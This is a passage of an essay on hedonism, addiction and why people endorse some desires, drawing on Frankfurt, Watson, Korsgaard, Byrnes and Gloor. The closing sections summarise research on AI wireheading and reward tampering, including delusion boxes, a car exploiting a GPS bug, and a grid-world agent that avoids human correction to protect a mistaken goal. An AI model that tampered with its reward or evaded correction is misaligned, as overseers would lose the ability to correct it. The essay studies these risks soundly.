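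A hedonist could say that the rats had an inborn expectation of pleasure. But people can also pursue a reward they say they don't feel. In a study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose had no detectable effect on their hearts, and they said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often, while insisting they had tried the two equally. This may not count as desire in the philosopher's sense, because they didn't know what they were choosing, but it does show that repeated choice is poor evidence of how much pleasure someone gets.

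### Why addiction is poor evidence of hedonism

The forum member's suggestion that drug addicts have found the way to a happy life conflicts with Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction. They propose that repeated drug use, especially in binges, makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people react more and more strongly to the drug and to reminders of it. This change, called sensitization, can last for years. It increases wanting but not liking, so a user may crave heroin far more than at first while enjoying it less.

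The older explanation is that addicts take drugs to escape withdrawal. Some do, and a personal hedonist would have the same reason to take them. But this doesn't explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, or why cocaine is so addictive even though quitting usually causes only mild, brief symptoms. Another suggestion is that drug taking becomes an automatic habit. That might explain why someone lights a cigarette without noticing, but not how people without money find a new dealer every week.

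Sensitization is unlikely to explain addiction fully. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it focuses on what drives people towards drugs and neglects what normally holds them back. Robinson and Berridge agree that poor self-control contributes, and say that many people who use drugs never become sensitized.

A person can be addicted to a drug without enjoying it or approving of taking it, so addiction alone doesn't show that someone endorses hedonism. Suppose Karl has taken heroin for ten years. He no longer expects to enjoy it, wants to quit, and has twice moved to another city to get away from his dealer, but he keeps relapsing. He would say that his daughter matters more to him than anything else, though someone who counted his injections would conclude that heroin does. His drug use is evidence against his own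 account only if we assume that people always do what they value most, and addiction gives us reason to doubt that.

A similar separation appears in some people who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease and develop urges to gamble, shop or have sex. One patient in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* masturbated up to ten times a day. She said the release excited her but did not satisfy her, because it made her want more.

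Some users may still be personal hedonists. A man who calls heroin the best thing in his life, has thought about the alternatives and would refuse a cure looks much more like Frankfurt's willing addict. Even he might be making the best of a craving he can't control. To find out, we would have to ask what he would want if the craving disappeared but he could still have the pleasure.

### Sugar and company against drugs

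In most of the early experiments, animals could take a drug or do very little. In a 2007 study, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Bordeaux gave rats an alternative. One lever delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave a short drink of water sweetened with saccharin. Both levers withdrew after each choice, so a rat could get only one reward at a time. Given this choice, 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and most rats kept it even after a period of taking more and more cocaine.

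In 2013, Ahmed's group reported that the share of rats preferring heroin to saccharin rose from 11% to 51% as their past heroin consumption increased, while the share preferring cocaine stayed at about 15%.

In experiments from 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between pressing for a drug such as methamphetamine and opening a door to spend a minute with another rat. The rats chose company almost every time, including those that had scored high on tests designed to identify addiction. They chose it less often when the researchers made them wait for it or paired it with an electric shock.

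These results show that a taste for drugs does not always crowd out everything else, but the test conditions favoured saccharin. Rats taste saccharin at once, while cocaine takes several seconds to affect the brain. The trials were also usually far apart, so each dose of cocaine had time to wear off before the next choice. When Ahmed's group made rats choose while still under the influence of cocaine, the rats chose the drug more often, apparently because cocaine reduces the appetite for sweet things. The alternative may therefore lose much of its appeal once a binge has started.

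The experiments count against the idea, which people often take from Olds's rats, that drugs overpower any other reward. But they don't show that rats have goals beyond pleasure. Sweet water is pleasant, and a rat may seek company because it feels good. A personal hedonist would also leave a drug for something more enjoyable.

### How many people become dependent?

Most people who try a drug don't become dependent on it. In 1994, James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler reported how many people who had tried each drug had ever become dependent on it, based on a survey of about 8,000 Americans aged 15 to 54. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a later survey of about 43,000 American adults to estimate a user's lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

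| | Had become dependent (1994) | Estimated lifetime chance (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tobacco or nicotine** | 32% | 68% |
| **Heroin** | 23% | – |
| **Cocaine** | 17% | 21% |
| **Alcohol** | 15% | 23% |
| **Cannabis** | 9% | 9% |

The second column is higher partly because it includes dependence that people had not yet developed when they answered. Both surveys probably missed many heavy users, who are more likely to be homeless, in prison or dead. Robinson and Berridge give a higher range for heroin, 25 to 40% of those who try it. They also report that fewer than 4% of people who receive opioids for pain go on to use them problematically, so exposure to an opioid is not enough by itself to cause problematic use.

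Nicotine has the highest rate in both columns, although few people would call smoking a great pleasure. If dependence rose with how good a drug feels, heroin and cocaine should come first. Cigarettes are legal and cheap, and a smoker takes hundreds of puffs a week, each quickly followed by a small reward. Easy, frequent access may therefore matter more than intensity.

We can't infer from the figures what would happen if everyone tried heroin, because those who try it may be more impulsive or unhappier than those who refuse, know more people who use it, or have less to lose.

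### When other goals give way

Human evidence on alternatives is harder to interpret than the rat experiments, because people with satisfying work and close friends differ in many other ways from those without them. One of the most informative cases is the return of American soldiers from Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins found that about a fifth of enlisted men had become addicted to narcotics there, mostly heroin or opium. Only about 5% of those men became addicted again in the year after they came home.

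At home they had families, jobs and safety, so the result fits the idea that heroin displaces other goals mainly when those goals are out of reach. But heroin was also harder to get in America, and the men had left behind nearly everything that reminded them of it. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until the plane is about to land. Being on a plane doesn't give them better things to do, but they know they can't smoke, and nothing around them suggests that they soon will.

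Alternatives also have to be rewarding soon enough to compete with the pleasure. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats had food in front of them but starved, because they had only an hour a day and stimulation was quicker. Venniro's rats chose company less often when they had to wait for it. Many of the things people care about most are slow to come. A father may value a good relationship with his son far more than a drink, but still choose the drink each evening because he can have it in five minutes.

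Having a family nearby did not protect the thalamic patient. Her stimulator acted almost instantly, never ran out during the day and required only a turn of the dial. Someone who wanted to keep such a device without losing everything else would probably do better to make it slow, inconvenient or available only at certain hours than to rely on their love for their family. She seems to have understood this, since she asked other people to limit her access while she still wanted it limited.

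## Why does a person stand behind some desires and disown others?

When the woman with the thalamic electrode begged for less access to it, she was putting her family and her health ahead of a pleasure, whereas other people put the pleasure first.

Two hypothetical people, Oskar and Ines, take opposite views of hedonism. Oskar lives in a surfing town where people admire anyone who knows how to enjoy life. He believes that all that matters to him is how his own days feel, and he is glad to be that way. Now and then he has an urge to give his savings to a hospital, but he dismisses it as left over from a strict childhood. Ines has spent twenty years classifying the mosses of a small island. Nobody reads her work, and her neighbours think she is wasting her life. On cold mornings she longs to stay in a hot bath, and she is annoyed with herself for it. Both want pleasure and something beyond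 it, but Oskar stands behind his desire for pleasure and Ines behind her curiosity.

### Desires about desires

Oskar wants his desire for pleasure to be the one that moves him, and Ines wants the same for her curiosity. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) calls such wants second-order volitions. This describes what endorsing a desire is, but not why Oskar and Ines endorse different ones. The paper allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, on any basis or none.

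The description also leads to a regress. Suppose Ines's curiosity counts as her own only because she wants it to move her. She might disown that second desire too, so it would count as hers only if she had a third-order desire behind it, and so on without end. Frankfurt saw this problem and answered that when a person commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If someone asks Ines whether she really wants to want to be curious, she can reply that her decision to stand behind her curiosity already settles that question and any about still higher orders.

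The philosopher Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), thought this reply was either lame or an admission that orders of desire are not what matters. Second-order desires are still desires, so they only add to the desires in conflict, and a person might be as indifferent to them as a wanton is to his cravings. If a commitment settles the matter, Ines could commit herself directly to studying mosses. Watson thought people usually do something like this, asking first what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they want to act on.

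*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes two more answers that Frankfurt gave later. In 1988 he compared endorsement to checking a sum. Someone who finds no discrepancy could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary. In 1992 he proposed that a person endorses a desire by being satisfied with it, which means having no inclination to change. This ends the regress, because the absence of an inclination is not another desire.

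Peeters considers satisfaction too weak a condition for standing behind a desire. A man who has tried nine times to stop drinking may be too tired to want to change, but few people would say that he now stands behind his drinking. Rostbøll's *Freedom as Satisfaction?* traces the trouble with Frankfurt's replies to an ambiguity in Frankfurt's early work about whether a free will is one that could have been different or one that its owner is satisfied with.

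The philosopher David Velleman doubted that disowning a desire is good for people. Freud's patient the Rat Man both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks this made him ill, because the hatred remained as strong as ever. By the same reasoning, Oskar's urge to help the hospital is as much a part of him as his love of surfing, even if he disowns it. Scanlon notices that over twenty-five years Frankfurt himself became less concerned with which desires belong to a person and more concerned with whether it is healthy to be wholehearted about them.

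### Looking for a reason

Watson himself argues that people stand behind what they value. A man losing badly at squash may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good about doing so. A person's values, as Watson uses the term, are the aims and principles she would defend, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good life. Pleasure can be among them. Watson mentions a report that H. G. Wells considered sex and the creation of a world society the most important themes of his life.

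A desire can also sound like a value without being one. A woman brought up to think divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after she stops seeing any reason to stay married. Watson thinks her aversion, like hunger, is then not a judgement of hers. Oskar sees his urge to help the hospital in the same way.

Oskar's love of pleasure may not fit this account well. Watson admits that most people have no fully worked-out idea of the good life, but thinks everyone has some aims and principles they are willing to defend. Oskar may simply like a life of pleasure and feel no need to defend it, without ever having concluded that it is the best one.

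The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives reflection a larger role. In her account, animals act on what they want, but people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. It does if it holds up under reflection, because that is what she means by "reason." Her test, taken from Kant, is whether the person could accept acting on the desire as a law for themselves.

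One of her examples is a lawyer whose late client seems to have left his fortune to medical research. The lawyer finds a more recent will, which leaves everything to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer could secretly destroy the newer will, but she would hate herself for it. However, she believes that people disapprove of such acts only because they usually do harm, and this one would do good. She concludes that her guilt gives her no reason to keep the will, and she would cure herself of the guilt if she could. So reasoning can lead someone to disown even a moral feeling.

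Korsgaard points out that the lawyer could ask the same question about her wish to do good, and then about whatever she appeals to next. She could stop only at a standard that nobody can question, yet on Korsgaard's view nothing counts as a reason until a person has endorsed it. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything instead of just watching, and how it determines what the reasons are.

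Oskar and Ines could each examine their own desires and still endorse them. Oskar might say that nothing has ever mattered to him except through how it felt, and Ines might say that mosses are worth understanding. Korsgaard would probably tell Oskar to keep reflecting, since she argues that everyone has obligations to other people. But she is mainly asking what gives a reason its authority, not why two people accept different reasons.

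If the rationalist account describes how people actually think, people who can no longer defend a desire will stop standing behind it. The lawyer's case fits this prediction, but it fits less well with philosophers who know all the same arguments about the experience machine and still disagree about whether to enter.

### What would the people I admire think?

Peeters suggests a less flattering explanation. Suppose a student is jealous of a classmate's grade and wants both to hurt him and to congratulate him. The student stands behind the desire to congratulate him, but perhaps only because he wants others, and himself, to see him as a decent person.

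Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025) develops a similar idea into a general theory. He proposes that the brain produces a reward, which he calls Approval Reward, when someone we like or admire feels good about us. A boy tells a joke, his older cousin laughs, and the boy feels wonderful. Later he gets a weaker version of the feeling by imagining that his cousin can see him. Imagining an audience is quick and easy, so Byrnes thinks most people do it perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He caught himself doing it when he wondered why he always rereads his blog posts after someone important to him praises them. He thinks he is enjoying each paragraph as that reader would.

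Byrnes gets from approval to endorsement by distinguishing feeling a pain in one's knee from thinking of oneself as a person with an injured knee. The second means viewing oneself from the outside, which he argues brings other people's reactions to mind. A woman who asks whether she wants to be motivated by a certain desire has to picture herself as someone motivated by it. If the people she admires would like what they saw, the picture feels good and she regards the desire as her own. If they would cringe, the desire feels like an urge that has come over her. Byrnes thinks the same feelings determine where she applies willpower and what she would change about herself if a drug could do it.

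His example is someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends love the outdoors and laugh at bookworms, she will say she meant to go for a walk but couldn't put down her stupid book. If they admire learning, she will say she meant to read but was too restless.

This easily explains Oskar, whose friends would admire his surfing but be puzzled by a gift to a hospital. It doesn't mean that he, or anyone else, secretly wants only approval. When Byrnes brings a friend good news, he believes he wants her to be happy. Approval may have helped create that want without being what he wants, much as surprise and pleasure created the girl's wish to make her brother laugh.

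In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes contrasts people with a planning agent that has no Approval Reward. If the agent wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep wanting this, because that makes it more likely to succeed. Its second-order desires follow only from its first-order ones. It might resist a desire that gets in the way of another, but it has no separate standard for judging them. People, by contrast, often want candy and wish they didn't, and many are content to think they will care about different things in twenty years.

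But echoes explain a good deal of human endorsement too. The thalamic patient had an ordinary reason to want to be rid of her craving, since it kept her from her family. The man who avoids a meditation workshop because he wants his disarmament project to succeed is protecting his goal just as the agent would. Byrnes accepts that people's second-order desires come mainly, but not entirely, from approval. An echo can't explain why a man would wish he grieved more for his father if nobody would ever know and grieving wouldn't help him get anything else he wants. Byrnes could say that the man dislikes his image of himself as a cold son, while Korsgaard could say that he sees a reason to grieve.

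Byrnes hypothesizes that Approval Reward comes from a circuit of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the cells he has in mind. His evidence for the effects of Approval Reward comes mostly from everyday observation and introspection.

Byrnes also thinks that sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward, and that this may be why some of them seem to lack a firm sense of self. But one reader of *Social drives 2* wrote that she is extremely sensitive to other people's opinions and yet has almost no capacity for guilt, even after seriously hurting people she loves. Byrnes guessed that she feels guilt without noticing it, which may be right but is hard to test.

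The theory also makes it too easy to find a suitable audience after the fact. The woman who disowns her aversion to divorce may deeply admire her parents, who would be horrified by a divorce. Byrnes could answer that she now imagines her divorced friends' reactions. He says that people who rebel against norms almost always get other norms from somewhere, perhaps from film characters. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to find out whom people admire before asking which desires they disown.

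### Two routes to pride

Ines is a harder case because nobody admires her. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a man called Bob could come to take pride in being a wine connoisseur.

On the person-first route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs. He enjoys impressing them, then enjoys imagining that he impresses them, and eventually thinks of himself as a connoisseur. On the desire-first route, Bob begins by loving the taste of wine. When he sees someone else getting excited about wine, he finds that exciting and begins to admire the person. He then becomes proud of loving wine because someone he admires would approve of it.

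Byrnes suspects that the desire-first route also involves what he calls cross-talk between thoughts. In his example, an eight-year-old begs him to watch him beat the boss in a video game. Byrnes tells the boy bluntly that he doesn't care, watches, and then repeats it. The boy beams and thanks him, so excited about the game that he seems to feel his own excitement in whoever is watching. Byrnes first explained this as the typical mind fallacy, which Gloor suspects some hedonists of committing. Byrnes now leans towards thinking that the effect doesn't require a false belief, but he is still unsure how it works.

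Ines may have taken the desire-first route. Perhaps she loved mosses as a child, came to admire a botanist who died a century ago, and feels when she works late that he would approve. Byrnes explains his own honesty in a similar way. He hates being confused, loves understanding things, and has come to take pride in getting them right. He hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. That would be strange if he mainly wanted the approval of whoever was in the room.

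If Ines has no such botanist and never thinks about how she looks from outside, Approval Reward can't explain why she stands behind her desire to understand the mosses. An echo could explain it, because she would understand less about them if she stopped caring.

Oskar may have loved pleasure all along and moved to the surfing town because nobody there would look down on him for it. Byrnes notes that people whose friends disapprove of their interests may lose touch with them and make new friends who approve. So even if people endorse the desires their friends admire, the friends may not be the cause.

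### How a goal outlives the needs behind it

Gloor accepts hedonism as a personal choice but not as an objective truth. On his account, a goal can last even if no one admires it. He calls an objective a life goal if someone pursues it for its own sake and with an optimizing mindset, which includes looking for better ways to achieve it and guarding against losing interest in it. A doctor who is devoted to her patients but never asks whether she could save more lives in another job has only what he calls a life plan.

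People adopt life plans and life goals to meet needs, such as status or curiosity. Ines may have taken up mosses because a teacher praised her. If this were only a life plan, she would probably have moved on when the praise stopped. With a life goal, the part of the mind that makes plans comes to identify with the objective more than with the needs that first made it attractive, so she carries on after the teacher has died and the work has made her lonely. Gloor thinks the objective has to fit a person's idea of who they are, and that it helps if the new identity is somewhat rewarding at first. People who later give up a life goal may feel that their past self was somebody else.

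This fits Ines well, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that wants fade when they stop bringing reward. Gloor accepts that even the most dedicated people may abandon their life goals if circumstances become bad enough. Or Ines's work may still reward her briefly each time she identifies a specimen.

Gloor argues from introspection that people choose life goals much as they choose how to spend a weekend. Suppose he is deciding whether to go skiing or stay at home. He pictures both, and describes them to himself differently as he leans towards one. If he leans towards skiing, staying warm and cosy starts to seem lazy and boring. He stops when he feels comfortable with the decision, which is not the same as predicting which weekend would be happier. People have no common scoring system for such choices, so they reach different answers depending on their temperament, experiences, relationships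 and which options occur to them.

Someone considering personal hedonism can picture what it would do to their friendships. Gloor writes that a hedonist has to regard every relationship as a placeholder until something better comes along, which many people may be able to accept, though not everyone. One person might feel free when picturing this, and another might feel sick.

By Gloor's definition, though, Oskar may not have a life goal at all. Someone who seriously tried to have as many happy days as possible might spend the next few decades mainly working to extend their life, but Oskar surfs in storms and never sees a doctor. Gloor remarks that spending decades this way can feel almost like living for somebody else, because only a distant future self would benefit.

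Oskar might reply that his goal is to be the sort of man who enjoys today. Gloor allows for such goals, and gives the example of Achilles, who leaps into every battle because the bravest warrior would not stop to weigh the risk. Gloor suggests that people with these goals imagine a judge of character and try to act in ways the judge would approve of, which sounds a lot like Byrnes's imagined audience. But if Oskar wants to be a carefree surfer, and not merely to feel like one, he has a goal that the experience machine could not fulfil, and he would be wrong to call himself a personal hedonist.

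### The self that other people see

Psychologists have studied a related question by asking people about the "true self", the most essential and authentic part of someone's personality. In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that observers are more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they consider morally good. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a replication of two of their studies, cites evidence that people across ages and cultures also tend to regard their own true selves as good.

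Drugs make a useful test because they can change someone's character without any reflection. In one experiment in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, participants read about a man called Jim who took either a good drug or a bad one and then became either morally better or morally worse. Whichever drug he took, participants judged him to be much further from his true self if he had become worse. Participants also rated how much Jim had changed as a person. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, a good drug that improved him seemed to change him about as much as a drug that made him worse. The paper proposes that people assume a good true self, but says other theories could also explain the results.

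These judgements can differ from what a person endorses. Frankfurt mentions people who are moved by kindness when they intend to be nasty. A debt collector, for example, might want to be ruthless but keep letting poor families off. In Frankfurt's terms, he disowns his kindness, but participants in these studies would probably say it is the real him.

This is also a reason to be careful with Frankfurt's examples. Many readers agree that the unwilling addict's craving is not really his own, but they may think so because he wishes to be rid of it, as Frankfurt intends, or simply because they think addiction is bad. The debt collector's case separates the two explanations, because what he disowns is good.

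The findings on how people see their own true selves fit Byrnes's theory, since someone who pictures herself as an admirer would see her should regard her admirable desires as most her own. The findings fit Watson's theory almost as well. If people stand behind what they value, and most people value kindness, then most people will count kindness as part of who they are. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to study people who judge a desire to be good while everyone they admire despises it, or who judge it to be bad while everyone they admire approves of it.

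Most observers would probably say the real Oskar is the one who wants to help the hospital. His friends might say he was repressed as a boy and found himself when he learned to surf. Both groups would be reporting their own values, and Oskar could reasonably ignore both. The research is less informative about Ines, because classifying mosses is neither kind nor cruel.

### What would change their minds?

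Suppose Oskar has to move to a town where people admire charity, and Ines learns that someone else classified the same mosses years ago.

| | Oskar in the charitable town | Ines after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Frankfurt** | No prediction | No prediction |
| **Watson and Korsgaard** | Still endorses pleasure, unless he finds a reason not to | Stops endorsing the work, unless she finds another reason for it |
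| **Byrnes** | Starts to disown his love of pleasure, if he comes to admire his neighbours | Stays proud of the work, if her pride comes from loving mosses |
| **Gloor** | Still endorses pleasure, if it is a life goal | Stops if she wanted the mosses classified; continues if she wanted to live as a botanist |

Frankfurt was describing what endorsement is, not what causes it, so his theory makes no predictions. The predictions in the other rows are all conditional, and most of the conditions are hard to check in advance. Byrnes's prediction about Oskar is the easiest to test. Some colleges assign new students to dormitories at random, so researchers could ask these students whom they admire and which of their desires they would take a pill to remove, then ask again a year later. The pill question matters because a student who only wants to please his new friends might say he approves of charity,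 but would have less reason to want his other desires gone.

If students came to disown what their new friends looked down on, that would support Byrnes's theory. But they would also have spent a year listening to their friends' arguments, and might believe the arguments had persuaded them. Researchers could check by having other students hear the same arguments from people they don't admire.

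## Would an agent that could control its own reward choose to?

A student can only imagine a pill that removes an unwanted desire, but an artificial agent might be able to edit the program that rewards it. Whether the agent would want to depends on how it judges its plans.

A reward-maximising agent picks the plan that it expects to bring the most reward signal in the future. A goal-based agent predicts what the world would be like after each plan, and picks the plan whose outcome is best by its present goals. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give formal definitions that amount to this:

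value to a reward-maximising agent = sum of (probability of each outcome × reward received in it)

value to a goal-based agent = sum of (probability of each outcome × how well it meets present goals)

Their example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it expects to win 70% of its games and lose the rest, playing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to either kind of agent. It could also rewire its sensor to report a reward of 1 whatever happens, but it would then run out of time and lose.

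| | Play chess | Rewire the sensor and lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-maximising agent** | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Goal-based agent** | 0.4 | −1 |

Both agents play the same chess until they can reach the sensor, so an observer can't tell from their games how differently they will behave later.

Everitt and Hutter compare this with the experience machine, which they say a reward-maximising agent would enter and a goal-based agent would not. But a goal-based agent would stay out only if its goals concerned something outside itself. An agent whose one goal was to have pleasant experiences would also enter, and it would be the most like a personal hedonist of all these agents. A reward-maximising agent has what Byrnes calls a strong wireheading drive, but it doesn't have to feel anything.

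### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use a hypothetical "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. Their agents resemble AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. No real computer could run AIXI exactly.

Rewards in their model range from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the agent's confidence that a delusion box exists, and *r* the average reward it can get without using the box. If it tries the box, it can expect a reward of at least *p*, because a working box gives 1 every time. If it doesn't, it can expect at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), because even in a world without a box it could never get more than 1. Trying the box is therefore better whenever

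*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent whose reward averages 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, while one that averages 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. Both will use it eventually, since exploring the world can make an agent almost certain that the box exists.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated a small version of this. A reward-maximising agent that could plan six steps ahead searched a maze for a reward dispenser. When a tile that would let it modify itself came within six steps, the agent went straight to it. From then on, every action brought the maximum reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

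Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal would use the box too, if its goal is about what it observes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. The car is like the father who wants only peace of mind about his daughter on the mountain.

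An agent that wanted to predict its inputs correctly would also use the box, to send itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that sought knowledge would not use it constantly, because it would learn nothing from messages it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent might be the best basis for an AGI. But in Aslanides's simulations, two knowledge-seeking agents found a source of random noise and stopped exploring, because noise never becomes predictable. A third, which measured knowledge differently, explored normally.

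### Goals about the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to keep agents out of the delusion box, based on how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about how they are according to his picture of the world, built from what he has seen and heard. A film of happy dogs wouldn't change his beliefs about his own, because he knows it is a film. An agent of this kind would first learn a model of the world and then judge plans by what the model predicts about the things it cares about, and fooling its own senses would only make the model worse.

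Hibbard supports this with two worked examples, not a general proof. Everitt and colleagues add that the method works only if the part of the program that scores outcomes can interpret the agent's beliefs. One model might store "90% sure the diamond is here" as the numbers 0.9 and 0.1, and a retrained model might store the same belief as 0.1 and 0.9. A scoring rule written for the old model would reward the opposite of what the programmers wanted.

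It is also hard to write down a goal such as "make humans happy" in a form that a computer can use, whereas anyone can press a button when they are pleased with a result. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest an agent that treats reward as evidence about what people want. It may take an action only if, for each possible reward, the probability of seeing that reward afterwards equals the probability that it is deserved. Suppose the chess program doesn't yet know which positions are wins, and thinks that rewards of −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely to be deserved. If it rewired its sensor, it would be certain of seeing a 1 but would still think it had only a one in three chance of deserving it. These probabilities differ, so the rule forbids the rewiring.

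Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk is evidence that the fridge contains some, but deciding to look shouldn't make anyone more confident that it does. Someone who holds a picture of milk in front of his eyes as he opens the fridge has made sure he will see milk whether or not any is there.

### When a little interest in reward is enough

People are neither pure reward maximisers nor indifferent to how they feel. Suppose an agent gives reward a weight of *w* and outside goals the remaining weight:

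value = *w* × reward + (1 − *w*) × outside value

An agent gives weight *w* to its own reward and 1 − *w* to outside value. Ordinary life provides 1 unit of each, for a total of *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1. A machine offers 100 units of reward and no outside value, for a total of 100*w*. The agent enters the machine if 100*w* is greater than 1, so a weight just above 1% is enough. An agent with a weight of 2% would still enter, even though it cares 49 times as much about a unit of outside value as about a unit of reward.

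Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that people refuse the experience machine because it would satisfy only the part of their values that concerns their own happiness. But under his own formula for a parent's values, a parent who cares about their children can still choose the machine. The parent gives full weight to their own happiness and half weight to that of each of two children. If everyone has one unit of happiness outside the machine, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the machine gave the parent 100 units and the children were left with none, the total would be 100, so the parent would enter.

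The parent might stay out if extra happiness became less and less valuable. Tomasik notes that evolution should favour animals that get bored, since an animal that never tired of one source of reward might use it until it died of exhaustion. The table below shows how large *w* has to be for the agent to enter, under three assumptions about what reward is worth, all of which value one unit of reward at 1.

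| How the value of reward grows | Weight needed if the machine gives 100 units | Weight needed if it gives 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth the same | 1% | 0.01% |
| Each doubling adds about the same amount, log₂(1 + reward) | 15% | 7.5% |
| Value approaches a ceiling of 2, 2 × reward / (1 + reward) | 50.5% | 50% |

Any agent that gives reward some fixed weight, however small, will choose a powerful enough machine if there is no ceiling. A ceiling of 2 changes this, because an agent that gives reward less than half the weight will then refuse the machine no matter how powerful it is.

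Human pleasure probably has a limit, as Arpaly argued about the joys of Red Sox fans. An artificial agent's reward is a number in a computer, which can go much higher unless programmers limit it. But a limit on reward at each moment doesn't limit the total if the machine also makes the agent's life much longer.

The amount of outside value at stake also matters. If a doctor's work were worth 100 units of outside value instead of 1, she would need a weight of just over 50% to enter, even if every unit of reward counted the same. Some people may not weigh things this way at all. A man who has promised to look after his brother may think that no amount of pleasure would justify breaking the promise.

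We therefore can't tell how much else someone would give up for reward just from knowing that their wireheading drive is weak. Two women with weights of 0.5% and 3% might both stay home with a sick child rather than go to a party, and live very similar lives until somebody offers them the machine. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. But few people have much at stake in a pizza, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would give up for pleasure.

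### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent in the machine might be perfectly content. Tomasik suggests that whether it enters depends on whether it judges the choice by its current values or by those it will have afterwards. A change that made it stop pursuing its goals would usually be a disaster by its current values.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. It is why Byrnes's cancer-curing agent wants to keep wanting a cure, and it applies to changes the agent could make to itself as well as to changes by other people. Hibbard also proves, under some standard assumptions, that an agent able to rewrite its own goals would choose not to.

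This protects an agent from wireheading, but it protects mistaken goals equally well. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simple grid world in which the programmers want an agent to collect diamonds but mistakenly reward it for rocks. A person standing on one square will correct the mistake if the agent passes. On other squares, the agent can change what it is rewarded for itself.

| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
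|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will receive | Changes its rewards so that both rocks and diamonds count, then collects both |
| By its present rewards, foreseeing that a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the person and the special squares, and collects rocks |
| By its present rewards, ignoring the effect of any change on its later actions | Doesn't avoid the person, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
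| By what the person really wants, which it tries to learn | Goes to the person at once, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row never wireheads, but it is the only one that brings no diamonds. The agent in the third row is easier to correct, but for the same reason it would not protect a good goal from an accident. The agent that tries to learn what people want has to know that the person it learns from is trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues also warn that it might go to unacceptable lengths to find out what people want, such as interrogating them by force.

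People are often less protective of their goals, and Byrnes explains this by Approval Reward. Suppose a man cares mostly about his own comfort but admires his aunt, who spends her weekends visiting prisoners. If he imagines how he looks to her, he may come to wish he were more compassionate. He might then take a pill that would make him so, even though it would lead him to spend his Saturdays in ways he now finds dull.

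Bostrom's account allows for this, since he recognises that an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting compassion to move it more than comfort does. The man judges the pill by his present wants, one of which is to have different wants. An AGI with Approval Reward might revise its goals for the same reason, though not necessarily for the better. If it most admired people like Oskar and his surfing friends, it might decide to care more about pleasure.

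### Cohen and Turner

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper that sufficiently advanced agents would interfere with their own reward. Cohen explains their thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box accurately displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. Programmers point a camera at the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent doesn't know how the world works, so it has to learn which actions raise the number.

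So far, the agent's experience fits two theories equally well. Its reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera records. The agent can find out which by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen's main point is that if people can think of such a possibility, a very advanced agent will too.

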